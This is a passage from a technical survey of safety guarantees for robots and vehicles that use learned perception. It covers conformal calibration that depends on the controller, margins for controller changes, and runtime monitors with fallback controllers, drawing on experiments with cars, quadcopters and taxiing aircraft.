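The main comparison is with a baseline that also uses conformal prediction but averages over rooms and states. In simulation, the worst-case method enlarged the boxes by 0.75 metres on each side, while the baseline enlarged them by 0.05 metres.

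Dixit and colleagues tested both in 100 new simulated rooms with one to five chairs. The robot with the worst-case boxes never collided. At every error rate they tried, the baseline marked part of a chair as free space more often than permitted.

They also changed the planner, giving ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal. With the baseline, the share of runs with a misdetected chair rose from 54 to 64 per cent, while collisions fell from 14 to 2 per cent. With the worst-case boxes, misdetections rose from 0 to 2 per cent and there were no collisions under either setting. An engineer could not have predicted the change in the baseline's collision rate from the calibration, because it resulted from one planner parameter and collisions fell even as misdetections rose.

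The tests on the real robot used an enlargement of 0.73 metres and 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. The robot was safe in 90 per cent of the trials, against a target of 85 per cent. With the baseline's 0.02 metres, it misdetected a chair in every trial and collided in half of them. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, but 30 trials are too few to measure the safety rate precisely. If 27 were safe, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent. The real rooms also held more chairs than the simulated ones used for calibration, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

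### The price of covering every controller

"Every state" in this method means a fixed sample of 2,000 positions, since nobody can compute the boxes from infinitely many. Dixit and colleagues keep the robot inside the tested region by having the planner build its routes from the same 2,000 positions. The guarantee does not cover images taken between sampled positions, and a planner with a different sample would need a new calibration. The guarantee also holds only if the chairs do not move, and it covers only chairs that the camera can see, so the planner has to treat hidden space as possibly occupied.

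The method is conservative because one bad viewpoint determines the enlargement for a whole room, even if the robot never goes there. The enlarged boxes leave only about 0.4 metres of a 1.8-metre gap free. The misdetection rates are also evidence of this conservatism, since the calibration allowed 15 per cent and the simulated robot had 2 per cent or less. The rate is presumably this low because the robot passes through only a few of the 2,000 positions as it crosses the room.

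A better network reduces the enlargement. Dixit and colleagues retrained 3DETR on some of the 400 rooms and calibrated on the rest. With 200 rooms for each, the enlargement was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94 per cent of runs. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement was 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76 per cent of runs, because a smaller calibration set requires a more extreme percentile.

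### Adding a margin for each change

A bound that covers the worst case over all states is overly conservative if the engineer only wants to adjust the controller slightly. The 2025 method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead adds a margin that depends on the size of the adjustment. Their paper studies how other road users react to a car rather than perception error, but the circular dependence has the same form.

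A car predicts a pedestrian's path and plans to stay away from it by the minimum safe separation plus a margin r. Changing r changes how the car drives. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so this also changes how the pedestrian walks and how wrong the prediction is.

In each episode of the method, engineers drive many times with the current radius r, record the worst prediction error of each drive, and use conformal prediction to compute a bound q. This bound is valid for the current driving policy, so before they switch to a new radius r′, they need a bound for the new policy.

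Let β be the furthest that the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's commands. Switching policies can then raise the worst prediction error by at most β times the change in commands, so the new radius must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + β·(largest difference between the commands planned for r′ and for r).

This condition is implicit, because the commands on the right depend on r′. One way to solve it is by search: pick a value for r′, run the planner, and check the inequality. The alternative is to assume that the planned commands change by at most L per unit of radius. With κ = β·L, the condition follows from

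r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

For κ below one, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κ·r)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r,

r′ = (q − κ·r)/(1 − κ) if q > r.

If the current radius is 1, the measured bound is 0.5 and κ is 0.25, then r′ = (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6. Reducing the radius by 0.4 can raise the error by at most 0.1, and 0.5 + 0.1 is 0.6, so the new radius is just large enough. A radius equal to the measured 0.5 might be too small, because reducing the radius by 0.5 could raise the error to 0.625.

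If the measured bound is above the current radius and κ is at least one, no radius satisfies the inequality, because enlarging the radius may increase the error by at least as much. The small-gain condition failed for the same reason when the error slope was steep.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for each episode, whether or not the radius ever settles. If r′ satisfies the condition and the planner finds a feasible plan, a new drive is safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ over the recorded data. The first radius must be safe without any data, so they start with a very large one. The confidence applies to each episode separately. In their experiments δ is 5 per cent, so the union bound gives no guarantee that covers 20 episodes together. An engineer who needs the whole series to be valid has to choose a smaller δ.

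### When the radius settles

Let r* be the radius for which the true error bound equals the radius in use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from r* by at most

2·κ/(1 − κ).

One κ in the numerator comes from the pedestrian's response to the current radius and the other from the added margin. The factor is 2/3 for κ = 0.25 and reaches 1 at κ = 1/3, so their theorem guarantees convergence only below 1/3. Even below 1/3, sampling error keeps the radius from settling exactly. If each measured bound is within C of the true one, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3·κ) of r*, a distance of 4·C for κ = 0.25 and 10·C for κ = 0.3.

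The limit of 1/3 on κ comes from updates that increase the radius. For updates that reduce the radius, the same derivation gives a factor of 2·κ/(1 + κ), which is below one for every κ below one. The update rule also implies that, without sampling error, a radius that starts above r* never falls below it. Starting with a large radius can therefore work even when κ is well above 1/3.

### A pedestrian and six quadcopters

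In the first case study, a simulated pedestrian walks in a straight line but is pushed sideways when the car comes near. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately left this reaction out of the car's prediction. They recorded 1,000 drives per episode, with a target coverage of 90 per cent.

With the margin, the radius fell from its large initial value to about 0.78, the car reached its goal more efficiently, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. Without the margin, each new radius was the latest measured bound, and coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes, then recovered once the radius stopped changing. The simulation's design suggests why. A car that keeps a large distance hardly affects the pedestrian, so the measured errors are small. The next policy takes the car much closer, the pedestrian steps aside, and the prediction is wrong by more than the new radius.

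Two rules that kept the first measured bound for all episodes settled on a radius of about 0.54 and also had almost no coverage. Both produced lower planning costs, so an engineer who looked only at performance would have preferred them. (Lost coverage is not the same as a collision. It means that the pedestrian was outside the region the plan allowed for, and in this simulation pedestrians move away from the car.)

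In the second study, one quadcopter flies among five others. The radius started at 8 metres and κ was 0.6, which is outside the range of the convergence theorem. The first measured bound was about 1.31 metres, so the rule gave a new radius of (1.31 + 0.6·8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. By the fifth update the radius was about 1.02 metres. Each of these updates reduced the radius, and the factor for reductions at κ = 0.6 is only 0.75, so the convergence is less surprising than the theorem alone would suggest.

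This study gives little evidence about whether the margin is needed, because all the update rules, including the one without a margin, were safe in 100 per cent of flights. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among agents that all did the same, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the first quadcopter changed its own.

### Recalibrating without a margin

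Earlier methods also alternate between calibrating and planning, but they add no margin to the error bound for the change between rounds. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a robot first plans a path through a crowd as if its predictions were perfect. It then simulates how people would react to that path, calibrates the prediction error on the simulated reactions, and plans again with the new error bound. It repeats these steps until the plan and the bound stop changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

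If the limit is reached before convergence, the robot follows a plan with an error bound computed for the previous one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore describe this guarantee as valid only after convergence, which nothing ensures. Huang and colleagues reduce the risk by penalising large differences between successive plans. They also run the intermediate plans only in simulation, where unsafe ones cannot injure anyone, but the final bound then depends on how realistic the simulated crowd is.

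Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give a condition for convergence. They treat one round as a map from the current distribution of trajectories to the next. The map has a unique fixed point if the sensitivity of the error bound to the distribution, multiplied by the sensitivity of the distribution to the bound, is less than one. The safety guarantee holds at this fixed point. To approach it gradually, they use a weighted average of the old and new bounds and stop when the bound changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

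In their experiments, an outdated bound could be too large or too small. With two simulated vehicles, only one of which allowed for prediction errors, calibrating once on 1,000 runs made the bound too large. Only 0.3 per cent of predictions fell outside it, when 15 per cent were allowed, and the vehicle sometimes got stuck, so it succeeded in 90.5 per cent of runs. Calibrating in four rounds of 250 runs raised the success rate to 96.5 per cent. With three vehicles that all allowed for errors, calibrating once made the bound too small, and 40.4 per cent of predictions fell outside it, when 10 per cent were allowed. Four rounds reduced this to 11.0 per cent, still slightly above the target, and retraining the predictor in every round reduced it to 7.1 per cent.

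The three-vehicle case also shows why it is risky to stop when the bounds look stable. When Binny and Dixit ran the version without retraining for more than four rounds, the bounds started to change again, and they concluded that its fixed point was unstable. An engineer who stopped at round four would have believed the guarantee applied.

### What would have to hold for perception error

A margin for controller changes relies on comparing two drives that differ only in the controller, with the same starting point, gusts and light. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same comparison for a group of agents, pairing each error before an update with the error that the same randomness produces after it. The comparison works because the engineer chooses the change and can calculate its size in advance. For conditions the engineer doesn't choose, such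 as traffic density, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, have to observe the condition during the drive and generate synthetic calibration data to match.

For the comparison to limit perception error, three things would have to be true:

- The perception error changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state, between any two states that the old and new drives might visit. The slope bound of Dean and colleagues is not enough, because it compares each state only with a training point. A detector that suddenly switches to another lane line violates the condition.
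- The two drives stay close together, in proportion to the change in the controller. This has to include the effect of the perception error on the steering.
- Every controller under consideration keeps the vehicle in the region where these multiples are valid.

The last of these is the familiar coverage premise, and adjusting for controller changes does not remove it. The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues makes it explicit by assuming that, for every margin in a chosen range, all trajectories stay in one bounded set on which the true dynamics, the model and the controller respond to changes at a limited rate. The model errors in that paper depend on the system's own state and command, so they resemble perception errors more closely than a pedestrian's reactions do, but the controllers still receive the true state.

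In the running example, suppose the engineer lowers k from 0.5 to 0.4, and the camera's error e(x) changes by at most 0.4 per unit of offset. Two cars, one with the old controller and one with the new, start at the same place within 0.5 of the centre and meet the same disturbances. The old controller's estimates never exceed 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the change in k adds at most 0.1·0.8 = 0.08 to the gap between the cars at each step. The new controller also shrinks the existing gap to at most 0.76 of its size at each step. The gap therefore never exceeds 0.08/0.24, or 0.33, and the error bound rises by at most 0.4·0.33, from 0.3 to 0.43.

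With that bound, the new car stays within 0.43 + 0.25 = 0.68 of the centre, which is inside the tested region. The full contract gives a largest error of 0.33 for k = 0.4, so the added margin is about four times as large as necessary. If k changes from 0.5 to 0.15 in one step, the same formula allows a gap of 3.1, which is far outside the tested region. The engineer would then have to reject the change or make it in smaller steps.

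The margin becomes much looser over long drives when small differences between two drives grow. If each step can enlarge a difference by 5 per cent, 50 steps can enlarge it more than elevenfold, and κ grows with it. Both papers by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, although this reduces confidence somewhat. As with Dean's error slope, the sampled estimate is an upper bound only under further assumptions.

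In the 2026 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that crosses a maze of 17 round obstacles, with κ = 0.3 and 200 calibration runs per episode. The margin settled within about two episodes. The model error stayed within it in 99.8 per cent of runs, against a target of 90 per cent. The figure was 87.2 per cent for recalibration without an allowance for the change and 66.8 per cent for a single calibration. The method exceeded the target partly because the calibration set is small, which forces it to use nearly the largest of the 200 recorded errors. All three methods avoided every obstacle, so they differed in how often the bound held but not in the number of crashes. On an inverted pendulum, a single calibration was good enough.

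Two other methods could reduce the margin. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calculates a separate bound for each region of the state space and enlarges each one, because a new controller can change which states the vehicle visits even within a region. *Conformal Policy Control* instead starts from the risk the engineer permits and calculates how much more likely the new policy may make any action. This limit does not work for a steering rule without randomness, which has no action probabilities to limit.

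## Checking at run time whether the system is still in the tested region

All the methods so far try to establish before a drive that the vehicle will stay in the tested region. The vehicle can also check during the drive whether it is still there and intervene before it leaves. It can either correct the state estimate before it reaches the controller or hand control to a simpler fallback, such as a controller that brakes to a stop. In the second arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, a verified safe controller takes over when the monitored state indicates danger (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026). With learned perception, however, the vehicle can monitor only an estimate of its state.

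### A monitor that relies on the contract it checks

In the running example, the obvious monitor raises an alarm when the estimated offset exceeds 1. Suppose the car has drifted to 1.2 and the error is −1.1. The estimate is then 0.1, so there is no alarm.

Even careful use of the contract cannot establish from an estimate that the car is inside the tested region. Within the region, only offsets between 0 and 0.33 can produce an estimate of 0.1, but the contract allows any estimate outside the region, so every offset beyond 1 can produce it too. An engineer who concludes from the estimate that the car is inside the region is relying on the error bound, which applies only if the car is inside.

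In their 2023 paper on weakest assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a system may not have access to its actual state, which is why it uses a neural network. More recent safety filters have the same problem. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) makes a filter more cautious when the state estimator reports more uncertainty, but its guarantee holds only if the estimator reports that uncertainty correctly.

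Other monitors check for signs that perception has become unreliable. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) widens the error margin as the network's measured uncertainty rises, but its assurances are only empirical. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that each assumption of a safety proof holds and combines these into a single probability. It calibrates the monitors on data, so the result again applies to a distribution of runs.

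### Preimages of perception contracts

The correction method of Miao and colleagues uses the contract backwards. It starts from an invariant set R, a contract M that holds over R, and a controller that keeps the vehicle in R when perception is perfect. At each time step it does the following:

1. Take the estimate y from the real perception map.
2. Form the preimage M⁻¹(y), which is the set of all states x for which y lies in M(x).
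3. Discard the states outside R.
4. Choose the state with the highest value of a risk function J.
5. Give the controller the estimate that perfect perception would return in that state.

Their Proposition 1 implies that the true state x lies in M⁻¹(y) if perception conforms to M, because y is then in M(x).

In the running example, the preimage of an estimate of 0.3 within the tested region runs from 0.14 to 0.67. With |x| as the risk, the controller steers as if the car were at 0.67. It moves the car 0.33 to the left, whereas the uncorrected controller would move it 0.15.

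Miao and colleagues prove that a vehicle in R is still in R one step later, provided that J ranks states by risk so that any command that keeps a riskier state in R also keeps every less risky state in R. Distance from the lane centre does not meet this condition for steering. Cars at 0.9 and −0.9 are equally far from the centre, but moving left by 0.45 brings the first closer to it and takes the second to −1.35. The correction still works in the running example, because the preimage contains offsets on both sides of the centre only when the estimate is within 0.1 of zero, and then every candidate is within 0.33 of the centre.

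Step 3 of the method depends on the theorem's induction over time. It can discard the states outside R only because the induction has already shown that the vehicle is in R. If the vehicle had left R, the method would still pick a state inside R whenever the preimage contained one, so it cannot detect a departure.

Two parts of the implementation are heuristic. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in the risk function by trial, and they approximated the preimage with a Bayesian neural network instead of computing it from a contract. The network, whose weights are random variables, predicts the state from the estimate. Querying it many times gives a spread of possible states, which serves as M⁻¹(y). They trained it on 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, recorded over three hours while a safe controller drove in 20 kinds of weather.

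### Results for adaptive cruise control

Miao and colleagues tested a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. One neural network detected the other car, and another, LaneNet, detected the lane. They combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios.

The car was safe in all 54 scenarios when it used true values instead of estimates. With the real perception map, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction kept it safe in those nine and made it safe in 33 of the other 45, or 73 per cent. Corrected drives took on average 2.8 per cent longer than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe by driving very slowly or stopping.

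Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to states outside the learned preimage. The preimage contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time on data from scenarios not used in training.

In the 15 scenarios that each controller failed without correction, correction prevented failure in all 15 with a simple kinematic steering rule, 12 with the Stanley controller and 6 with Pure Pursuit. All three controllers used the same camera, networks and learned preimage. If non-conformance explains every remaining failure, this is another instance of the circular dependence, because whether the preimage held along a drive depended on the controller.

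### Inverse perception contracts

Related work learns the backward map from the start. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) used the perceived state to compute a high-confidence set for the actual state, and improved the estimator and the controller together. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) then defined an inverse perception contract, which maps the perceived value and the vehicle's own state to a set that should contain the true value with high probability.

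In the implementation, a small neural network outputs the centre and shape of an ellipsoid. Training penalises both the volume of the ellipsoid and any failure to contain the true value.

The probability here is over the joint distribution of states, true values and estimates in the data. A learned inverse therefore depends more on the controller than a contract that holds at every state does. Suppose the car in the running example spends nearly all its training drives within 0.4 of the centre. Almost every estimate of 0.3 in the data then comes from an offset below 0.4, and a network trained to output small sets will leave out an offset of 0.67. But a car at 0.67 can also produce an estimate of 0.3 without violating the original contract.

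Sun and colleagues tested the method on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad and turn off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres long, 10 wide and 5 high. A camera located a printed marker on the pad, and a motion capture system supplied the quadcopter's position. Most of the perception error arose because the camera and the motion capture system were not synchronised.

The quadcopter measures the pad's position and computes the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is small enough to fit in the box, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measures again. When it lands, the motors stop inside the box if the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position. The quadcopter landed safely in 10 of 10 runs, while a version that always relied on its first measurement failed in 9 of 10. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.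 Sun and colleagues note that new measurements may not be more accurate, so the quadcopter may never land.

The training set had 5,000 samples from flights along preset paths. In a manual test flight, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19 per cent of measurements. That exact figure is doubtful, because the test had about 300 measurements and a single miss would be 0.33 per cent. As the camera's lag was increased in four steps, the miss rate rose to 0.93, 2.05, 4.07 and 11.05 per cent. The lag is not an input to the network, so the landing rule could accept a small ellipsoid without any sign that the contract no longer held.

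### An independent sensor

A second sensor breaks the circle if its error does not depend on the perception map it checks. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a classical algorithm using LiDAR, a laser range sensor, is certain to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses the detector to override a neural network that has missed an obstacle.

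The resulting car brakes more than necessary, partly because the safety layer doesn't know which lane an obstacle is in. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) therefore examine which outputs of the learned system the safety layer may use. They represent the software as a graph whose arrows show how faults spread. The safety layer may use lane detection if no path connects lane detection to obstacle detection in either direction. It may not use anything upstream of obstacle detection, because one fault could then disable both the obstacle-detection network and the safety layer that checks it.

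This definition of independence still allows a common cause. If one image-processing stage feeds both lane and obstacle detection, no path runs from one detector to the other, but a fault in that stage can corrupt both. The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection while lane detection is correct. It also assumes that the obstacles are static and the sensors work. The LiDAR detector has its own tested region, but the car can stay in it by limiting its speed.

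### Prediction from the last certified state

The vehicle can also use its earlier possible states to work out its current ones. Suppose it is certain to be in a set of states that lies inside the tested region. The contract then applies to the next estimate, so the true state is in both the set and the preimage. The vehicle keeps their intersection and applies its known command and the worst disturbances to obtain a set for the next step. If this set also lies inside the tested region, the contract applies again.

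The run-time check uses the same induction as before, but during the drive. It is not circular because the prediction places the vehicle in the tested region before the vehicle uses the new estimate.

If the car in the running example starts within 0.3 of the centre and receives an estimate of 0.3, its offset must be between 0.14 and 0.3. The controller moves it 0.15 to the left and the disturbance adds up to 0.1 either way, so the next offset is between −0.11 and 0.25. Without any estimates, the interval would widen by 0.1 on each side at every step, and the prediction could show that the car was still inside the tested region for at most seven steps.

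The prediction can also expose a broken contract. If the next estimate is 0.9, the contract implies an offset of at least 0.57, which the prediction excludes. The car should then start its fallback from the predicted interval. But an estimate of −0.2 when the car is at 0.25 also violates the contract, and it passes the check. The system would then wrongly place the car between −0.11 and −0.07.

*Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) computes guaranteed sets of this kind for moving obstacles from an initial set and bounds on disturbances and measurement noise. It assumes that the noise bound always holds, but with a perception contract, the vehicle must first check that the predicted set lies in the tested region.

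Păsăreanu and colleagues go further and build a monitor that is sound whatever the network outputs. It uses the network's estimates only to work out which command the controller will issue. In their model of a taxiing aircraft, the initial state is known and each command has one result, so the monitor can follow the true state exactly. If a wrong estimate makes the aircraft turn right from the centreline, the monitor next accepts only estimates that cause a left turn, and any other estimate triggers an abort.

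Such monitors are small. For a network with 303 possible outputs, the monitor had 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate. However, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. The model also doesn't include gusts, which would make the set of possible states grow, as they do in the running example.

### A fallback that starts while the contract still holds

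The remaining option is to leave a margin by switching to a fallback controller before the car reaches the edge of the tested region. In the previous section, a gentle controller that corrected only 0.15 of the estimated offset could take the car out of that region. Suppose the car uses the gentle controller by default and falls back to the original one, which corrects 0.5 of the estimated offset. Switching when the estimate reaches 0.9 is too late, because a car at a true offset of 0.99 may receive an estimate of 0.5, stay on the gentle controller and reach 1.015, where the contract no longer applies.

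Switching to the fallback at 0.48 keeps the car in the tested region. If the car is in the region and the estimate is below 0.48 in size, the contract limits the offset to 0.97, and the gentle controller keeps the next offset below 1. If the estimate is larger, the fallback keeps the next offset within 0.85. Either way, the car is still in the region when the next estimate arrives, so the induction continues. The monitor can rely on the contract because each switch happens before the car can leave the region.

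*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) combines such a margin with prediction and a separate measurement. At every step, the planner keeps a fallback plan that leads to a recovery set, where the vehicle can remain safely without its camera. For a drone, this could be a field where it has landed. The plan uses only measurements that Sinha and colleagues assume stay accurate, such as speed, and allows for every perception error within a chosen bound. If perception fails, the vehicle follows the plan from the previous step, which it computed from an estimate that was still reliable.

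In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down before the road until it found a plan that reached the far side. Another version, which planned its fallback only after the camera failed, landed on the road.

The safety theorem requires the perception error to stay within its bound until the switch, so the monitor must not miss the first fault. Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor with conformal prediction on whole runs, using the anomaly score at the first fault in each run. If the calibration runs use a different controller, the guarantee weakens by an amount they cannot bound tightly without further assumptions. They avoid this by recording the runs with the same controller and a monitor that knows the true state.

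The method was tested on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. It was calibrated on 100 runs in changing weather, then evaluated on 900 new ones. With a permitted risk of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which the fallback started would have failed without it. Once the aircraft has stopped, the method does not let it return to normal operation. Calibration also needs examples of failure. For a 5 per cent risk, engineers must record at least 20 runs in which the perception error exceeds its bound.
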